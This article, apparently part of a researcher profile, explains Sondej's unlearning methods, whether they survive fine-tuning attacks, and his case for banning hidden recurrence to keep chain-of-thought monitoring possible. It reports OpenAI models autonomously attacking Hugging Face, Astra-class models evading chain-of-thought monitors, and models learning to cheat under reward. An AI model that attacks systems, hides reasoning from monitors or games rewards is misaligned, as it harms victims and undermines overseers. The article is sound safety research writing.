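Before unlearning, Sondej and colleagues train a LoRA adapter, a small set of add-on weights, on the forget set to bring out the unwanted behaviour, similar to the adversary in MUDMAN. They add up the gradient over one pass through the forget set, filter it, apply it in a single update and discard the adapter. They use the ordinary loss with its sign flipped, and tested the method without retain training.

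The filter finds common directions in the summed gradient using singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into directions, each with a singular value that measures its strength. RepSelect weakens the top 512 directions in proportion to their strength instead of removing them. If three directions had singular values of 8, 4 and 2, the filter would multiply the activation's parts along them by 1/4, 1/2 and 1. It filters the output gradients the same way.

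The team now recommends a different version, which takes the directions from the retain set and divides by the squares of the singular values. In theory, this comes close to the update that does the most unlearning for a given effect on retained text. It did better in follow-up tests, but the main results don't use it.

Those results cover three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite) and five targets. Three targets are knowledge (WMDP biology, WMDP cyber, and facts about ten famous people) and two are tendencies (flattering users and giving abusive answers about animals). Each method had 30 tuning runs and the same limit on damage. In all 15 combinations, RepSelect lowered the probability of the unwanted answer after the attack 4 to 40 times as much as the best of five baselines. For biology on Llama, the probability was 16.8% without unlearning, 14.8% with the best baseline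 and 3.8% with RepSelect. Scores on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, fell by no more than half a point.

None of the baselines was CIR, MUDMAN or Circuit Breakers, so the results don't show whether RepSelect improves on Sondej's earlier methods.

The team also measured how much of each update fell in the top 50 directions, as a share of the part that lay in all the directions they analysed. On Llama, the share was 34% for a simulated attacker, 33% to 41% for the baselines, and about 6% for RepSelect. This fits the claim that most methods make their changes where an attacker will undo them.

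The ten strongest directions held 19.3% of the variation in activity on the forget set and 4.5% on the retain set, a ratio of 4.3. Among the weakest directions the team measured, the ratio was 1.4. By this measure, the top directions are the more typical of the harmful texts, which fits less well with the team's description of them as shared and the lower ones as specific to the forget set. A simpler reading is that harmless text varies less along each of the lower directions, so changes there do less harm.

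### What the formal bound covers

Sondej and colleagues also prove a bound on how far an attack can interfere with their unlearning. The bound assumes that the unlearning update completely avoids the top *k* directions of the forget-set gradient and that the attacker's update is a multiple of that gradient. The share of the attacker's update outside those directions, measured by squared length, is then the sum of the squared singular values after the *k*th divided by the sum of all the squared singular values. With singular values of 10, 5, 1 and 1 and *k* = 2, the share is 2/127, or less than 2%.

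RepSelect only weakens the top directions, though, and a real attacker takes many steps, and their direction changes as the model changes. The team derives an overlap of zero for an attacker who trains a LoRA adapter, but this assumes that training keeps the adapter within the top directions. The bound also limits only the overlap between two sets of weight changes, so an attack might still restore the answers in another way.

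The team tested RepSelect against two attackers who knew how it works and concentrated their changes in the lower directions. Both recovered less of the removed knowledge than ordinary fine-tuning did. Rounding the weights to lower precision and retraining on harmless biology text recovered almost nothing.

### Does disruptive unlearning last after all?

In most of these tests, the team stopped unlearning once the model's predictions on Wikipedia passages had shifted from the original model's by a KL divergence of 0.01. When they raised this limit from 0.003 to 0.3 for biology on Llama, the answer probability after the attack fell from 7.7% to 0.5%.

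That is hard to reconcile with the strict form of the 2025 claim, that unlearning done after slight damage doesn't last. At the two loosest limits, MMLU accuracy fell from the original 71.3% to 61.4% and 49.4%, which is much more than slight damage, yet the extra unlearning still survived the attack. Some of it may have survived because the model was too damaged for ten passes of retraining to repair. That explanation is less likely for limits up to 0.03, where MMLU accuracy stayed between 68.7% and 70.4%. But those limits are hard to compare with the old threshold, which was based on a rise in loss.

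A weaker version of the claim fits better. The baselines never got below 11%, however much disruption the team allowed, so extra disruption gave them little lasting unlearning. In early experiments with RepSelect, longer runs also unlearned more before the attack but held up worse after it. The 0.1% threshold seems specific to particular methods and tests rather than a general limit.

### Distillation after unlearning

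An alternative to finding the right weights to change is distillation, which trains a new model, called the student, to imitate the outputs of an existing one. If the existing model has unlearned an ability, its outputs no longer show it, so the student has little chance to learn it. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* tests this with students that start from random weights, and with UNDO, which saves computation by starting the student from a noised copy of the unlearned model.

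UNDO multiplies the weights by 1 − α before adding the noise. A larger α destroys more of the old model and takes longer to repair. In small models made to forget either Korean or multiplication and division, the strongest setting was as robust as training from scratch on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% of the computation.

The results on WMDP were weaker. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* reports that UNDO made Gemma-2-2B more resistant to relearning but lowered its MMLU score by almost 5 points, and that other methods had a similar trade-off. The team suspects the weaker results came from too little distillation, since they used only 0.015% as much data as the original training.

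A RepSelect run takes 5 to 20 minutes, whereas Sondej and colleagues estimate that full distillation takes compute on the order of pre-training. For a developer who already plans to distil a model, unlearning first adds little compute. Nobody has yet compared the two approaches on the same model under the same attack.

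## His arguments about harmful tendencies and hidden reasoning

Most unlearning research targets dangerous knowledge, but that wasn't the main reason Sondej took it up. In a June 2025 progress report, Sondej and colleagues call the unlearning of tendencies the "holy grail". Their examples include deceptiveness, power-seeking, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), cruelty, spite and a willingness to extort.

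### Removing tendencies before reinforcement learning

After pre-training, developers train a model with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and behavior that earns a high reward is strengthened. Sondej and colleagues consider this the main source of misalignment today. But RL can only reinforce what a model already does. For example, it can't reward cheating on a programming task if the model never tries to cheat. Sondej and colleagues therefore want to eradicate unwanted tendencies before RL starts.

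The argument doesn't require a tendency to disappear completely. Suppose a training run includes a million attempts at tasks where cheating is rewarded. A model that cheats once in 10,000 attempts will be rewarded for cheating about 100 times, and each reward makes further cheating more likely, while a model that cheats once in 100 million attempts will probably never cheat during the run. However, cheating has to be rarer in longer runs, and a model could also drift into cheating through a series of small steps, each of which gets slightly more reward.

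Sondej and colleagues concede that some tendencies may still develop during RL. They also expect tendencies to be harder than facts to separate from general abilities. For example, a model needs some understanding of deception to spot a scam or write a crime novel.

### Trials with cruelty and threats

An appendix to the MUDMAN paper describes an attempt to unlearn cruelty. Sondej and colleagues used questions and answers about animal abuse from BeaverTails, a publicly available safety dataset, as the forget set, and harmless answers from the same dataset as the retain set. They call the result a partial success. Disruption Masking helped somewhat, but the choice of loss function mattered more.

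Meta-learning had usually helped with knowledge and skills, but it did not help at all with cruel tendencies. The team found this puzzling and suggested that these tendencies may be more "shallow". That would fit their idea that the adversary helps by reactivating dormant circuits, since a shallow tendency would leave few of them to reactivate. But the score was the model's loss on a set of cruel answers after relearning. A high loss means that the model is unlikely to write those particular answers, but it may still be disposed to be cruel.

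In the comments under the progress report, Sondej described an early trial of unlearning a tendency to make threats, using the more selective technique that became CIR. The baseline quickly damaged the model's predictions on Wikipedia text, while the new technique looked "quite good". Adversarial fine-tuning still brought the threats back, perhaps a little more slowly than with the baseline. He said more results were needed.

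RepSelect later did better than its baselines on flattery and on abusive answers about animals, so the evidence has improved since 2025. But those tests used fine-tuning attacks. The argument is about a model that goes through RL afterwards, and neither the cruelty trial nor the threat trial tested that.

### Why not simply penalise bad behaviour?

Fabien Roger, who probably also wrote the comments on MUDMAN's numbers, said he didn't understand the hope for RL. He thought ordinary safety training should be enough to make a model so nice that it never tries anything evil, since that is a matter of behaviour. If the aim is instead a model that cannot relearn evil, he wanted to know what information unlearning would remove.

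Sondej replied that robustly suppressing the behaviour would be enough. But he expected later training to damage the suppression, so he would feel safer with the tendency removed from the weights. For tendencies, he thought resistance to every possible fine-tuning attack was too strict a requirement, and he aimed for resistance to attacks that take few resources.

Roger then argued that developers can penalise bad behaviour directly if they can recognise it. If they can't, they might train the model to unlearn it in settings where it is easy to check and hope that the effect carries over. He bet that this would do no better than ordinary penalties at preventing a model from learning to be nice where checking is easy and evil where it is hard.

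On penalties, Sondej answered that the simplest form of unlearning is the same operation as a negative reward. In basic RL, each update moves the weights by

*learning rate × reward × gradient of log p(text)*,

where *p* is the probability the model gives to the text it produced. With a reward of −1, the update makes that text less likely. Simple unlearning raises the loss, which is −log *p*, so it produces exactly the same update. The remaining difference is where the text comes from: in RL the model writes it, while in unlearning it comes from the forget set. Sondej concluded that improvements in selectivity would help both approaches.

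Roger accepted the similarity but found "unlearning" a misleading name for training a model to do less of something. Sondej agreed that the word might mislead and restated his claim to say that unlearning and negative RL updates both need to be more selective. This claim is more modest than his original argument. It supports selective unlearning as a better way to apply penalties, but doesn't settle how much it would help to remove a tendency first.

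He had a weaker answer to the worry about checking. He thought Roger was probably right if developers unlearn obvious misbehaviour while RL accidentally rewards the sneaky kind, because the combination would teach the model to distinguish the two. He was more hopeful about removing the tendency before starting RL. That depends on the unlearning generalising from obvious cases to sneaky ones, which he was "very unsure" about.

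Roger saw a different risk in each order. Training against bad behaviour before RL may discourage the model from trying it, but later training could weaken the effect. Training against it during RL avoids this but may teach the model to misbehave only where nobody can check. Training against it after RL may miss subtle cases. He considered all three acceptable and thought unlearning might improve the first, though he wasn't sure. For real products, he guessed that developers would do better to look harder for bad behaviour and fix the training tasks that reward it.

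Sondej proposed a test in an environment where some misbehaviour is easy to check and some is hard, but still possible, to check, though he considered it outside the scope of his current project. To settle the disagreement, researchers would need to compare at least three models: one that selectively unlearns the easy cases before RL, one that gets ordinary penalties for them before RL, and one that gets the penalties during RL. All three would need the same amount of RL on tasks that sometimes reward hidden misbehaviour. If the first model misbehaved less in the hard cases without losing more ability, that would be good evidence for Sondej's hope. If it improved only in the easy cases, Roger would be right.

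### The case for banning hidden recurrence

Sondej has also argued for keeping a model's reasoning where people can read it. Current models usually write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers monitor this text, the chain of thought, for signs of unwanted plans. It has already proved useful in investigating an attack that several OpenAI models autonomously carried out on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. According to the policy researcher Peter Wildeford, quoted in Kahn (2026), *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...*, reading the chains of thought was one of the only ways to reconstruct what had happened.

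The transformer, the standard design for language models, makes such monitoring easier. Information moves up through a fixed stack of layers before the model must write a token. This limits its serial depth, the number of reasoning steps it can perform one after another without writing anything down. A recurrent design can pass an internal state from one token to the next within a layer, so a long line of reasoning might never appear in the text.

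In December 2024, Sondej's *Testing which LLM architectures can do hidden serial reasoning* proposed banning, before they become standard, designs that allow complex hidden planning, or at least those above a certain model size. In an earlier forum comment, he argued for acting early because a rule meets less resistance while nobody has invested much in such designs. He would have allowed recurrence through language or images, which people can inspect, and considered a softer rule in case the ban made models much less capable.

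### A toy test of hidden reasoning

Sondej tested the technical part of the argument with two small models, a transformer and a Mamba, each with four layers. Mamba is a design with a recurrent module. The models read a list of words and had two tasks. In the visible task, they added up the number of letters, keeping only the remainder after division by 5, and wrote down each intermediate result. In the hidden task, each word stood for an operation, and the models could write only the final value. For the words "two", "double" and "one", with a hidden value that starts at 0, the tasks look like this:

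| Word | Visible task: letters so far | Hidden task: current value |
|---|---|---|
| two | 3 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| double | 3 + 6 = 9, remainder 4 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| one | 4 + 3 = 7, remainder 2 | 4 + 1 = 5, remainder 0 |

The training began with lists of one word and moved on to longer lists as the model mastered the shorter ones.

Sondej had expected Mamba to have no limit, but the transformer beat it. He traced the problem to Mamba's recurrence, which updates each channel (a number in its internal state) separately. If one channel stands for "the value is 2" and another for "the value is 4", the second can't switch on in response to the first. When he changed the recurrent module so that channels could interact, the model could solve the hidden task. It did slightly better without the non-linear function he had placed after that step.

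He concluded that recurrence enables hidden reasoning only if channels can interact. The modified model would be very slow on current chips, which he found reassuring for now, though he thought new hardware might change this.

He also trained five transformers with different numbers of layers. He expected each additional layer to allow one more hidden step, but the models needed about three layers per step. This estimate is rough because it comes from five tiny models, and he thought longer training would probably improve the ratio.

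The task is also less serial than it looks, because a model can combine the operations before it knows the value. Adding 2 and then doubling turns *x* into 2*x* + 4. Adding 1 gives 2*x* + 5, which has the same remainder as 2*x* when divided by 5, so the three words above amount to a single doubling. A network could reduce eight operations to one in three rounds by combining neighbouring operations in pairs. So one step per layer is not a theoretical limit, and the experiment is better evidence of what these designs learn easily than of what they can do. Success on long lists also doesn't prove that a model reasons in long unwritten chains.

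Sondej doesn't claim that limiting serial depth would make models safe. Many harmful actions, such as hiding a lie, need little planning, so a deceptive model could do a lot of harm with simple hidden motives. Visible text can also carry hidden information, as he acknowledged and a commenter argued at more length.

### Measuring unwritten reasoning

In March 2026, three researchers at Google DeepMind gave this idea a precise form in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026). They treat a model as a circuit of simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path through the circuit that doesn't pass through a step people can interpret, such as a written token. So that the measure doesn't depend on how someone programmed the model, they use the shallowest circuit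 of reasonable size that computes the same function. Finding that circuit is usually infeasible, so they calculate upper bounds on the depth.

For example, adding *n* numbers takes about log₂ *n* rounds, because a circuit can add them in pairs. A model's depth therefore grows only slowly with its width. The table shows how depth grows in different designs, where *L* is the number of layers, *D* the width, *T* the number of tokens and *R* the number of reasoning steps. The example uses *L* = 60, *D* = 4,096, *T* = 65,536 and *R* = 10,000, and leaves out constant factors.

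| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer that reasons in text | *L* × (log *T* + log *D*) | 1,680 |
| General recurrent network | (*L* + *T*) × log *D* | about 787,000 |
| Transformer that feeds its internal state back instead of text | *L* × *R* × (log *T* + log *D*) | 16.8 million |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude from such comparisons that "we may want to avoid recurrent architectures", which is close to Sondej's position, though they don't call for a ban. The upper bound for Google's Gemma 3 models rises from 4,490 at 1 billion parameters to 11,662 at 27 billion, so ordinary growth in size adds depth slowly. The measure's main weakness is that someone has to decide which steps count as interpretable. A chain of thought can also become hard to read without any change in depth.

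Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed a more specific version of the measure that distinguishes between recurrent designs. Mamba usually runs recurrently, but an equivalent calculation can process the tokens in parallel, so its depth is only moderately greater than a transformer's. This is consistent with Mamba's poor result in Sondej's experiment. The same reasoning applies to his modified Mamba without the non-linear function, because a circuit can multiply a long series of matrices in pairs. A ban on all recurrence would therefore include some designs that add little depth.

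### Do leading models now use recurrence?

Kimi-K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, uses a mechanism related to Mamba's. Redwood Research calls the extra depth from this mechanism somewhat concerning for monitoring, but less so than the same depth from additional layers.

The larger dispute concerns OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In September 2026, the news site The Information reported that Astra was a looped transformer, which runs data through the same layers several times before writing the next token. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt as saying that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said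 the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

Astra's recurrence differs from the kind Sondej tested. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* (2026) explains that the loops repeat the computation for a single token and don't carry an additional hidden state from one token to the next. A 32-layer model that runs twice has the same depth as a 64-layer model that runs once. Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, points out that looping doesn't by itself suppress visible reasoning, and that a larger model would also do more of its work internally.

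The size of the increase still matters. Redwood Research thinks OpenAI's previous models may have been shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were. Redwood expects the depth of ordinary transformers to double only every three or four years. Greenblatt also worries that OpenAI might be able to increase the number of loops easily. Huginn, an experimental looped model, was trained with an average of 32 loops and could use 64 afterwards, but it isn't clear that so many loops would be worthwhile in a leading model.

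Tests of Astra give some support to both sides. OpenAI reports that Astra-class models could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly in tests that instructed them to. The risk seemed mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning, and OpenAI saw no evidence of reasoning hidden in ordinary text. These results fit both the idea that complex plans still have to pass through visible text and Sondej's caveat that simple misbehaviour does not. Redwood Research says Astra is substantially harder to monitor than its predecessors, but that the cause is unclear and greater depth is only one possible explanation.

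Sondej's argument about timing has held up better than his choice of target. He warned that a ban would become harder once companies had a reason to use these designs, and they now have one. Kahn cites studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. But a rule against passing hidden states between tokens could miss Astra's loops, while a rule against all recurrence would also cover designs that add little depth. A limit on depth would fit Sondej's purpose better, although the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argues that such a limit is useful only if it is very low.

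Recent proposals are milder than a ban. Redwood Research wants companies to disclose the depth of their models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping chains of thought monitorable.

### Other forum writing

Sondej has also written a small number of other posts and comments on varied subjects. His profile on the Effective Altruism Forum, a sister site of LessWrong, lists 28 comments.

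One of his posts concerns cooperation between rivals, such as states or the owners of powerful AI systems. It builds on quadratic funding, in which a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If four people give $1 each, the project receives $16, with the other $12 coming from an outside pool. Rival superpowers have no such pool, so Sondej suggested a version without one, in which each party commits in advance to pay more if the others do.

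In *Mind is uncountable* (2022), Sondej argues that the world can't always be divided into separate experiences, just as conjoined twins don't always count clearly as one organism or two. His main premise is that a tiny physical change should cause only a tiny mental change. The premise conflicts with integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness whose mathematics allows sudden jumps. After objections in the comments, he accepted that a brain process with a sharp threshold could produce a real jump, and that brain imaging could test for one.

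Sondej has also built Tree of Tags, a tool that helps readers explore LessWrong and related forums by topic, and another that gives YouTube users more control over what they see. On the Effective Altruism Forum, he suggested giving new posts random votes to test whether a single early vote affects their final score.
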